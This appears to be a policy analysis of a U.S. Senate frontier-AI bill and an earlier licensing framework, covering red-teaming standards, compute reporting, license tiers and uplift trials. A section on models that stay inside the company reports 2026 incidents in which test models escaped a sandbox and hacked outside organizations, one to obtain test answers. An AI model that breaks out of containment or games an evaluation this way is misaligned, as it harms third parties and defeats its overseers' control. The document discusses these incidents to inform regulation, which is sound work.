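The duties the bill would impose during development depend on two sets of standards that officials would write later. Section 5(b)(2) of the U.S. Senate text gives the Under Secretary a year to issue "required standards for red-teaming practices and other appropriate techniques". These standards would apply to the development and training of covered models, "including during data curation and processing".

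Data curation means choosing and cleaning the material on which a developer trains a model. A standard might require developers to remove laboratory instructions for making a virus spread more easily. This would be harder to undo than a rule about what a finished model may answer, because it is easier to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning than to add detailed knowledge that the model never learned. But vaccine researchers use some of the same material, so a crude filter would make the model worse at legitimate biology. The sponsors presented the bill as light regulation, but setting such standards is a considerable power over how companies build their products.

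The cybersecurity standards would come from a different agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Under section 7, the head of CISA would develop or identify standards to "safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information" (weights are a model's parameters). Unlike the red-teaming standards, these have no deadline, and developers would have no cybersecurity standards to follow until CISA acted.

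Section 8(c) requires developers to implement both sets of standards and "report to the Under Secretary on the implementation". Section 5(a) gives the Under Secretary a year to set up the procedures for these reports. For cybersecurity, the procedures may include "ways for the Office to verify such implementation". The bill has no such provision for red-teaming, so the Office might have had to rely on a developer's own account of its testing until the developer sought to release the model.

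These reports would have contained less than those under Biden's order. A developer would explain how it was applying the standards, but the bill does not clearly require it to state when a training run would begin, how much compute the run would use or what the red team had found. The Office could demand additional materials once it had opened a pre-release review, but the bill gives it no comparable power to question a developer whose model is still in training.

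The bill also does not say when the reports are due. Section 8(e) provides that the Secretary of Commerce "may issue regulations to establish timelines", so the Secretary could have set no deadlines. The Secretary could also have used this power to restore something like the framework's notice before training. The bill already treats anyone preparing a training run as a developer, and some of the standards would apply to the choice of data, which comes before training. A regulation could therefore have required each developer to report on its data 30 days before starting. A company might have challenged it by arguing that a model with no American users was not yet a covered model. The sponsors could have avoided this uncertainty by keeping the framework's sentence on notice.

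A developer that ignored the standards or sent no reports would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A judge could conceivably order a company to stop training until it had secured the model's parameters. But officials could get such an order only if the company had broken a rule, not merely because they thought the planned model was too dangerous to build.

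### Identity checks on foreign customers

A company could try to hide a training run by not reporting it, but it would still have to buy or rent tens of thousands of advanced chips. If chip sellers and cloud companies also report to the government, officials can compare their reports with those from developers and look for undeclared runs.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed this approach before the senators did. CNAS (2023) recommended tracking the data centers that could efficiently produce frontier models, requiring minimum cybersecurity at those sites, and checking the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute.

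The framework would have made it fairly easy to compare hardware use with developers' notices of training runs. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of hardware for AI would report "large acquisitions or usage" and vet their customers, especially foreigners. If an American developer rented 60,000 chips for three months, the cloud company would report the rental. Officials who had received no notice of a training run could then ask the developer what the chips were for.

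The bill's checks apply only when a seller deals with a foreign person, so they would not cover the American developer's rental of 60,000 chips. In those deals, sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing providers would have to record the customer's name, internet address where relevant, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the customer) and where the customer would use the product. They would also have to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

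Foreign buyers could avoid much of this because the bill counts any company organized under American law as a United States person, whoever owns it. A Chinese firm could set up a company in Delaware and rent chips through it. The bill would not require the seller to ask about beneficial owners, the question that would reveal the arrangement.

The checks would also affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The bill sets no minimum size for a cloud provider and no minimum purchase. A student in Portugal who rents a small server for a website is a foreign person dealing with a provider, so the provider would have to collect the same information. Biden's order was more selective. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report a foreign customer's training run if it was large enough to raise concerns about cyberattacks, with an initial threshold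 of 10^26 operations. Those reports would have been more useful to the Office than a file on every foreign customer.

### The data center register

The bill's other source of information about hardware is a register of very large data centers. Owners would report any site with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the figure that Biden's order had used. The connection with the threshold for covered models is easy to calculate. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum during training, partly because they spend time waiting for data from one another. If they achieve 40% of it, a site at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, and the time needed to train a model with 10^26 operations is:

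10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So a developer could train a covered model at any site on the register in roughly a month. At the same utilization, training would take 58 days at a site with half the capacity and 116 days at one with a quarter of it, which is still a practical length for a large training run. The register would therefore omit many of the places where a developer could train a covered model.

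The number of chips that make up a registered site depends on how their speed is measured, which the bill does not specify. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, so a site would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 would be enough. Nvidia also advertises a mode that doubles the speed again by skipping some calculations, which would lower the number to about 25,000. Commerce's proposed rule excluded that mode, but the bill does not mention it. An owner with 60,000 chips could reasonably argue either way about whether it had to report.

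A developer could also divide a run between sites. The bill counts only machines that are "physically co-located", so two data centers in neighboring states, each with a capacity of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would both fall below the threshold. Working together at 40% utilization, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days if the distance between them did not slow the work. Three months before the senators introduced the bill, Commerce had dropped the co-location condition in its proposed rule, which would have counted any set of machines joined by a sufficiently fast network.

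The duty to register may not reach data centers abroad, even an American company's site in the Persian Gulf. The bill puts no geographical limit on the duty, but American courts generally assume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A foreign company that owned a site in its own country would have little reason to register in any case. The customer checks could still help reveal such sites, because an American chip seller would have to record where a foreign buyer planned to use the chips.

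The Office would know only the location and owner of the sites that did register. Biden's order had also covered their total computing power. Neither list would include the tenants, although several developers may train their models in a building owned by one cloud company. The table compares what the government would have learned under each of the three designs.

| Subject | Framework | Order 14110 and the proposed rule | Bill |
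|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Notice before each run | Quarterly notice of runs planned within six months | No notice |
| Models in development | Possible reports on safeguards and security | Training activities, security and red-teaming results | Reports on following the standards |
| Large data centers | Large purchases or use of hardware | Location and total computing power | Location and owner |
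| Customers for chips and cloud computing | Vetting of customers, especially foreign ones | Foreign customers' large training runs | Identity checks on foreign customers |

### Models that stay inside the company

The bill's main control applies when a developer provides a model to someone outside its custody. In July 2026, two companies disclosed incidents that happened before that point.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with some of their safeguards reduced to measure its full extent. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was more capable, and OpenAI later explained that it was a research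 prototype "never intended for public release", so even a perfect system of review before release would not have examined it.

Nine days later, Anthropic made a similar disclosure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reporting that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. The models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models apparently did not need to break out the way OpenAI's had.

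Anthropic found the incidents only when it went back through the records of more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). It began this review after OpenAI's announcement. Under a law that relied on developers' reports, the government would have learned nothing about these incidents until the company looked for them.

The bill's red-teaming standards might have helped. Both companies were testing their models for dangerous cyber abilities, and the standards would govern that kind of work. The Under Secretary could have required developers to isolate such tests properly and monitor them as they ran. That would have been a sensible rule, and it could have applied long before release. The cybersecurity standards would have been less relevant because they are meant to protect a developer's parameters and secrets, and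 the victims here were other organizations.

Even under the bill, a developer would have had no duty to report an incident, so it could have described its testing procedures to the Office without mentioning that a model had hacked another company. The internal models might not have been covered at all, because a covered model must be accessible to users in the United States. The public also does not know whether they exceeded 10^26 operations, and if they didn't, neither the bill nor the framework would have applied to them.

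For models above the threshold, the framework would have done somewhat better. Its definition does not depend on who can use a model, so developers would have had to notify the government before training the internal models. Officials could then have asked how the companies planned to contain them. But the framework did not provide for incident reports either, and its security standards were meant to prevent leaks and theft, not the escapes MIRI had asked the senators to guard against. The damage in July 2026 fell far short of a catastrophe, but well-meaning developers caused it by accident in both cases, and a law written with misuse in mind handles such accidents poorly.

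Of the three designs, only Biden's order would have given officials a clear basis for asking about the incidents. It required reports on red-teaming results, and Commerce proposed asking about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". But quarterly reporting is too slow for an emergency. OpenAI made its announcement six days after the July reporting date, so the next regular notice would have been due on October 15. The company would then have had another 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, so it could have waited until mid-November to give a full account.

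The federal arrangements in 2026 were voluntary. Under the order Trump signed in June, developers may ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. According to the White House text, they may also give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. It also noted that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, a risk that any compulsory early-notice scheme would share.

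The largest American developers do cooperate. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as members of the Commerce Department's program for testing models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic were already members when their models attacked other organizations. Like the bill's review, the program focuses on models that companies intend to release.

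European officials have faced the same question under a law that is already in force. In October 2026 the European Commission asked both companies for information about the incidents, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of its new powers. The EU's AI Act exempts research activities, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January. Those sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies.

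## The tiered deployment license of April 2024

Under the framework, developers would have notified officials before training a model, but officials could have vetoed only its release. To release a finished model, a developer would have had to "undergo evaluation and obtain a license from the oversight entity", according to the U.S. Senate text.

The framework describes the license in only four sentences. They limit what officials could consider and suggest how a license might vary with the danger, but leave Congress to write most of the procedure.

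### Three models and three licenses

Officials could consider only whether the model "has incorporated sufficient safeguards against the four identified risks". They could not reject a model because it was biased, wrote propaganda or threatened jobs. They also could not weigh its benefits against its risks, as a drug regulator does when it accepts a medicine's side effects because it saves lives.

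The Future of Life Institute preferred a broader question, recommending in June 2024 that developers prove a system's "safety, security, and net public benefit" before releasing it. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, also thought benefits should count, but acknowledged that they remain too hard to measure for a good comparison. The senators' question would have been easier to answer, but it left out benefits, even when a model helped hospitals far more than it helped criminals.

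The license would also set how widely the developer could share the model. For example, the framework suggests open-weight release for low-risk models and "vetted customers or limited public use" for riskier ones. Three invented models, each trained with more than 10^26 operations, illustrate how officials might have applied the license.

Alder writes and translates well but knows little about laboratory work or hacking. Evaluators fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests, as a hostile user could, and find that it still gives a novice little more help than a search engine would. Officials therefore license it for open-weight release.

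Birch is excellent at helping with laboratory work. It can explain why an attempt to grow a virus failed, which is useful to both vaccine researchers and terrorists. The developer runs a second program on its servers that checks every question and blocks the dangerous ones. Evaluators spend weeks trying to get past this filter and rarely succeed. Officials license Birch for limited public use, so anyone can open an account and use it, but only through the developer's own service.

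Cedar finds unknown flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them. A filter would help less here, because a bank testing its own systems and a criminal attacking that bank might type the same request. Officials license Cedar for customers such as power companies and operating system makers, after checking who they are and what they plan to do.

The framework does not define "limited public use". It could mean a cap on the number of users, a version with some abilities switched off, or access through the developer's service, as with Birch.

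Birch also shows a problem with the test's wording. The framework requires the model itself to have incorporated safeguards, but Birch's filter is a separate program, so a strict official could ignore it and deny the license. That would be a mistake, since MIRI told the senators that monitoring a model's inputs and outputs is imperfect but more effective than fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests. Congress would have needed to make clear that such monitoring counts as a safeguard.

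### Why breadth of release matters

Suppose that three weeks after Birch's release, someone posts a phrase online that gets the model to answer forbidden questions. The developer can change the filter that afternoon, close the accounts that used the phrase and check what those users learned. If the developer had published Birch's parameters instead, it could do none of this. Anyone could run a downloaded copy without the filter, and the developer would not know who had one.

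Breadth also affects how many dangerous people a model reaches:

expected number of misusers = number of users × share who would misuse the model

If one person in a million would use Cedar for a serious attack, a public service with 50 million users would reach about 50 such people. Forty vetted organizations with 25 authorized employees each would have 1,000 users in total, so the expected number of such people among them would be 0.001, before vetting lowers the share. These figures are invented, but they show how a license could reduce the risk from a model without changing the model.

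Vetting customers works less well if they receive a copy of the model's parameters. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. A license for vetted customers would therefore need to specify whether they could hold the parameters or only use the model on the developer's servers, which the framework does not address.

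Mistakes would also be harder to correct in the open-weight tier. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug regulators can take a medicine off the market if it turns out to be dangerous. Officials who wrongly licensed Birch for public use could likewise order its developer to shut down the service. If they wrongly licensed it for open-weight release, withdrawing the license would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would leave existing copies in use. Officials should therefore demand much stronger evidence before allowing open-weight release, although the framework sets no standard of proof for any tier.

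### What the framework leaves open

The sponsors called their proposal the start of a dialogue, so gaps are to be expected. Congress would have had to fill at least six:

- The only criteria for the tiers are "low risk" and "higher risks". The framework does not explain how officials should measure risk or what would justify an outright refusal.
- Officials have no deadline for deciding.
- A license has no stated length, and the framework does not mention renewal.
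- A developer has no procedure for moving a model to a wider tier after improving its safeguards.
- Officials have no stated power to withdraw or narrow a license when they learn of a new danger.
- A developer has no stated right of appeal. General administrative law would probably let it challenge a refusal in court, but the model could be out of date before the court ruled.

The missing deadline could have caused the most trouble, because under a license official silence means no. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, took a median of 10.1 months to review standard drug applications in 2018, according to figures collected by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. MIRI's estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months gives a rough idea of what such a wait would mean for a model:

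2^(−10.1/8) ≈ 0.42

By the time officials approved the model, a competitor could train an equally capable one with about 42% of the compute.

Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart medicine that the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials have a reason to be slow, since the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices when they delay a useful one. A fixed deadline would have reduced this problem, though officials might then have refused any model they had not finished examining.

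Updates raise a similar difficulty because developers change their models constantly, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year. Guha and colleagues ask how large a change should be before a developer has to apply again. If every change required a new application, a developer that discovered a way around Birch's filter might have to wait for permission to fix it, but if none did, the license would soon cover a model that nobody had evaluated. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe some future updates in their first application, so that one approval covers them. Congress could have done the same for security fixes while requiring a new evaluation when a developer adds training or connects the model to new tools.

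### The case for a license

Punishing companies afterward does little to prevent the harms on the senators' list. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, no company could pay for the damage, and a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little reason to fear a larger fine. Governments require advance permission for nuclear reactors, new medicines and passenger aircraft for much the same reason.

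A license also requires the developer to make the case for release, and the Future of Life Institute wanted developers to bear that burden of proof. Otherwise officials must find the danger themselves in a product that the developer understands far better than they do. An agency with few AI experts would find it easier to judge a developer's evidence than to produce its own.

Carpenter and Ezell explain how a veto improves testing. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The company also knows it will return with another product, which gives it a reason to keep the regulator's trust. That reason is strong for drug makers because they earn more from new medicines than from old ones. AI developers similarly depend on a steady supply of new models. A duty to report test results,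 such as the one in Biden's order, creates less of this pressure because a bad result does not by itself delay a sale.

Even supporters of licensing wanted to use it sparingly. Guha and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere to require licenses for models that "pose risks to public safety above a high threshold of severity". The framework was similarly narrow, covering only future models and four dangers.

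Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval work and find that advanced AI meets them only partly. They do not conclude that Congress should adopt a license. The table applies their main conditions to models above the framework's threshold.

| Condition | New medicines | Models above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know what they are approving | A molecule stays the same | Fine-tuning and new tools change a model after approval |
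| Officials can identify the companies | Drug makers are well known and register drugs for study | Few companies can afford such large training runs |
| Tests measure the risk | Doctors have long experience with side effects such as liver damage | Nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Officials can see the tests | Outside scientists help design and analyze trials | Companies do much of the testing in private |
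| Officials can detect unapproved products | Doctors and insurers help keep them off the market | Large data centers are visible, but developers can work abroad |

Compute thresholds help most with the second condition. The third is the hardest, and Carpenter and Ezell name it and enforcement as the two greatest obstacles. They stress that these conditions could improve. American drug regulation began mostly without a veto, and officials and scientists learned what to test under those lighter rules. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and drugmakers did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962.

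On this view, a government should start with reports and voluntary tests and add a license once it knows how to judge the results. But as Carpenter and Ezell admit, learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The sooner people expect dangerous models, the less willing they will be to wait for the tests to be ready before requiring a license.

### The objections

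Of the responses that Senator Jack Reed's office invited, only MIRI's is publicly known. MIRI did not object to the license but feared that pressure on officials would produce weak rules and "an illusion of safety". No comparable letter from an AI company or an open-source group is known, so the case against licensing comes mostly from writing about other proposals, some of them much broader.

#### Barriers to entry

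Guha and colleagues cite a study which found that bringing a new medicine to market in the United States costs a median of $985 million. They worry that a license for AI would likewise suit large companies that can afford lawyers and testing staff, and could amount to a partial ban if the requirements were heavy enough.

The comparison with drug regulation overstates the problem for the framework. Most of the cost of drug regulation comes from experiments on patients, and licensing a model would require nothing as expensive. The license would also apply only to developers that could already pay for a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The objection is stronger for organizations that adapt someone else's large model, because the framework does not define a developer. If it treated fine-tuners as the bill later did, a university that fine-tuned Alder and wanted to share the result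 might have needed its own license.

#### Capture by incumbents

An agency is captured when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, which Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote in 2023, argues that this danger is greatest when an agency oversees a single industry, because established companies help write the first rules and then both they and the agency have an interest in keeping disruptive newcomers out. At a Senate hearing that May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for licensing, and Senator Dick Durbin joked that companies were telling him, "Stop me before I innovate again!" Thierer and Chilson were struck by how warmly senators received Altman.

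The framework lets officials consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, which gives them fewer excuses to favor a friend. Congress could also have required officials to publish the reasons for their decisions and to wait before taking jobs in the industry.

But critics are right that the framework as written lets companies use the tiers against competitors. A company that sells access through its servers loses customers when a competitor gives away a similar model. It would profit if officials moved that competitor from open-weight release to limited public use, and it could argue for this on safety grounds, perhaps sincerely. The framework has no criteria for the tiers and no appeal, so the competitor would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

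#### Weak tests

The value of a license depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. Car regulators design crash tests to resemble real accidents, but Guha and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. They ask how officials could set a standard for a product when nobody knows all the ways people will use it.

The framework partly avoids this difficulty because evaluators would only have to decide whether a model had adequate safeguards against four kinds of weapon, not whether it was safe for every purpose.

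They would still have trouble proving that a safeguard works. If evaluators make n random attempts to obtain a dangerous answer and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, so almost 1,000 of a million similar attempts by the public might succeed. Real attackers also share the tricks that work, which makes the estimate optimistic. Carpenter and Ezell add that people tend to test for disasters they have already imagined. Financial regulators tested institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices.

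Poor tests weaken the case for any review before release, including the bill's. They are a bigger problem for a tiered system, because sorting models into three groups takes more precision than picking out the few that are plainly dangerous. Where the evidence is poor, officials could first limit a model to vetted customers and widen access as they learn more. AIGI recommends this kind of repeated assessment, from before training until after release. For this to work, the framework would need a procedure for moving models between tiers.

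#### Harm to open-weight developers

The Abundance Institute (2024), a think tank that favors light regulation, defended open weights in a comment to the Commerce Department. It argued that officials should presume that openness does more good than harm, as it has in software. One study it cited found open-source components in 96% of 1,607 code bases, including commercial ones. Guha and colleagues add that outsiders are more likely to find a system's faults when they can examine it freely.

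The senators did not propose to ban open weights, and a model like Alder would have received the widest license. The comparison with ordinary software is also weaker than it looks. The 96% figure shows that open code is useful, but not that it is safe to publish a model that helps amateurs make pathogens. Users of open software can install a corrected version when someone finds a fault, but a person who downloads a model to misuse it will keep the old one.

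A harder problem for open-weight developers is that fewer and fewer models might qualify for their tier. If officials ignored safety fine-tuning, as MIRI wanted, Alder would pass because it lacks dangerous abilities. But as general-purpose models improve, fewer of the best ones will lack those abilities. Companies with hosted services could keep releasing stronger models behind filters, while open-weight developers would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from their models or stop at a lower level of ability. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are. It would have been a large change to the market, and the framework's single clause about open-source deployment does not address it.

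#### Free speech

Critics of licensing also raise a constitutional objection. The R Street article suggests that if computer code is a form of speech, then algorithms are too, and that compulsory audits could lead to political interference. An open-weight license would be most exposed to this argument because it requires permission to publish. The framework's narrow test would help the government's case, since officials could not consider opinions in a model's output. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how courts might treat licensing under the First Amendment and administrative law, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers design it carefully.

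### Tiers without a license

Developers can restrict access without a law. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for use in securing their software, under a program called Project Glasswing. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less certain.

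Mythos Preview was close to the imaginary Cedar, and Anthropic chose the tier that the framework suggests for such a model. About two months later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This resembles Birch's license. The safeguard works only because the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls.

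The episode suggests that the tiers were practical and that a developer can move from one to the next in weeks, but it does not show that companies will always choose well without a license. Anthropic decided for itself which organizations qualified and when its safeguards were good enough for the public, and a competitor with a similar model could have sold it to everyone in April.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, brought the government into this process on a voluntary basis. Under the order, developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model with advanced cyber abilities and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive it next. Those partners get early access partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

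The partners resemble the framework's vetted customers, and the government is involved in choosing them, which goes further than Anthropic selecting them itself. But the order contains no tier for limited public use or open weights, and no test for when a model can be released beyond the trusted group. Officials cannot use the order to refuse a release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement.

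That disclaimer followed a public argument within the president's camp. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House called off a May signing ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. The May draft already disclaimed any licensing but offered the government up to 90 days of access, which the final order cut to 30.

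The Congressional Research Service warned that a 30-day review might be too short to identify a model's risks. Evaluators would need much of that time just to try Birch's filter properly. But a short voluntary review avoids the delays that critics of the FDA complain about, since the developer can go ahead when the 30 days end.

Both sides of the licensing debate criticized the order. In reactions that Lennett collected, Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Thierer mocked "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and expected officials to use the order to gain wider control. That month, the Commerce Department gave his suspicion some support by using export restrictions to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Under a published license with fixed criteria, companies would at least have known what officials could demand.

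### An open-weight release from China

The Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot released the model on October 23, 2026, and published its parameters on November 4.

For an open-weight model, this filtering is a better safeguard than refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. But its effect was modest. It lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement, which fell from 57.5 points to 48.

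If Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeded 10^26 operations, officials applying the framework would have had to decide whether this was a "sufficient" safeguard. Moonshot had made a real effort at safeguards, which are what the framework tests. But the license tiers depend on risk, and a model that scores 81% on a hacking test is hard to call low-risk. A license for limited public use, with the parameters withheld, would probably have been sensible. The framework's text would also support the opposite decision, because how the two standards fit together is left undefined.

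Denying a license in the United States would not have kept the parameters of similar models off the internet. Guha and colleagues expected foreign developers to evade a license, and Carpenter and Ezell thought that international agreement would matter far more for AI than for medicines. The senators partly anticipated this, since their letter called for the framework to serve as a basis for international coordination. Without such coordination, a license could keep an American company from publishing a model while a Chinese company published one that was just as good at hacking. The license would still have had some value, because the most capable models came from American companies and a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to repair their software.

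### The bill has no tiers

The senators dropped the license and its tiers from the bill, without any known public explanation, and relied instead on a power to prohibit releases. The bill's definition of deployment does not distinguish between narrow and wide access, so it covers both giving Cedar to forty vetted organizations and posting its parameters online. The developer would have to run the same test and send a notice in both cases, although posting the parameters is far more dangerous and cannot be undone.

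## The test a model would have to take

Section 5(c) of the U.S. Senate text and related provisions describe the bill's pre-release test in four steps:

1. The Under Secretary designs the evaluation with eight agencies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency, and sets a level of baseline risk for comparison.
2. The Under Secretary writes "standardized rubrics", or scoring guides, for judging the results and sends them to Congress.
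3. The developer runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results.
4. If the Under Secretary opens a review, the Office scores the results with the rubrics and decides whether the developer has done enough to reduce the named risks.

The evaluation and the rubrics would both be due one year after enactment. The Secretary of Commerce could take the first 180 days to set up the Office, which would leave its staff about six months to write them. Congress would receive the rubrics, which would show how strictly the Office graded, but not necessarily the questions.

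The evaluation has to assess what a model can do, and the rubrics whether it "has incorporated sufficient safeguards". A model can be both very capable and well guarded, for example if it excels at laboratory work but runs behind a filter. The bill does not specify whether a developer should test such a model with its filter on or off.

The evaluation must also let the Office examine a model's training data and parameters. Officials could check the data to see whether a developer had removed material about dangerous pathogens. The bill does not explain what they should look for in the parameters, which people can't read the way they read text.

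### Risk above the baseline

The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of a person's ability to create one of the named threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". It contains no formula, but one simple way to make the comparison is:

added risk = chance of success with the model − chance of success without any covered model

In a hypothetical test, officials choose a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of making a weapon, then measure how many amateurs can complete it. The figures in the table are invented.

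| What the amateurs can use | Share who succeed |
|---|---|
| The internet and AI models below the compute threshold | 2% |
| All of that, plus Birch with its filter on | 3% |
| All of that, plus a rival's open-weight covered model | 8% |
| All of that, plus Birch with its filter off | 9% |

Birch adds one percentage point of risk with its filter on and seven with it off. A sensible rubric would use both figures, because the second applies if someone gets past the filter or steals the parameters.

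The rival's model does not affect this calculation, because the baseline excludes every covered model, including those already on the market. Birch's developer could not defend Birch by pointing out that amateurs can get nearly the same help elsewhere. A more lenient rule would compare each new model with the best one already available. Under that rule, Birch would add one point with its filter off and none with it on.

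A good argument for the lenient rule is that once anyone can download the rival's model, keeping Birch off the market protects almost nobody and deprives vaccine researchers of a useful tool. But the lenient rule lets danger build up in small steps. If six models in a row each raised amateurs' success rate by one point, taking it from 2% to 8%, each would look almost harmless next to the one before. Under the bill, the sixth model's added risk would be six points. The bill's comparison is therefore safer, though an Under Secretary would struggle to explain why a company could not sell its model when a rival was already giving away an equivalent one.

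The baseline includes models below the compute threshold, so it can rise. If someone published a small distilled model that let 7% of amateurs succeed, unfiltered Birch would add only two points instead of seven, even though Birch had not changed. This makes some sense, since prohibiting Birch would then achieve less. But the test would also become more lenient as the models the bill doesn't cover became more dangerous.

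The bill does not specify how large an increase is too large, or whether to measure it in percentage points or as a multiple. A model that raised an amateur's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would multiply it by ten but add only 0.09 percentage points. If 1,000 people tried, about one more would succeed on average. That would be intolerable if success meant starting a pandemic, but much less serious if it meant breaking into a few email accounts. The Under Secretary would therefore have had to set different limits for different harms.

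### Trials with novices

Researchers can estimate how much risk AI adds by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks modeled on producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

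Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. By the formula above, the models' added risk was −1.4 percentage points.

So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds, so the result does not show that AI made them worse. The AI group also got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

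Tests on paper and computers have found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of questions that both groups answered, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The study was less rigorous than the laboratory trial because it assigned only some participants at random. Still, the two results suggest that AI helps novices answer questions about laboratory work far more than it helps them do the work.

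The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on hacking, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks and gave half of the participants AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by five points for more technical participants. Most differences in the trial were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

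### Setting a pass mark

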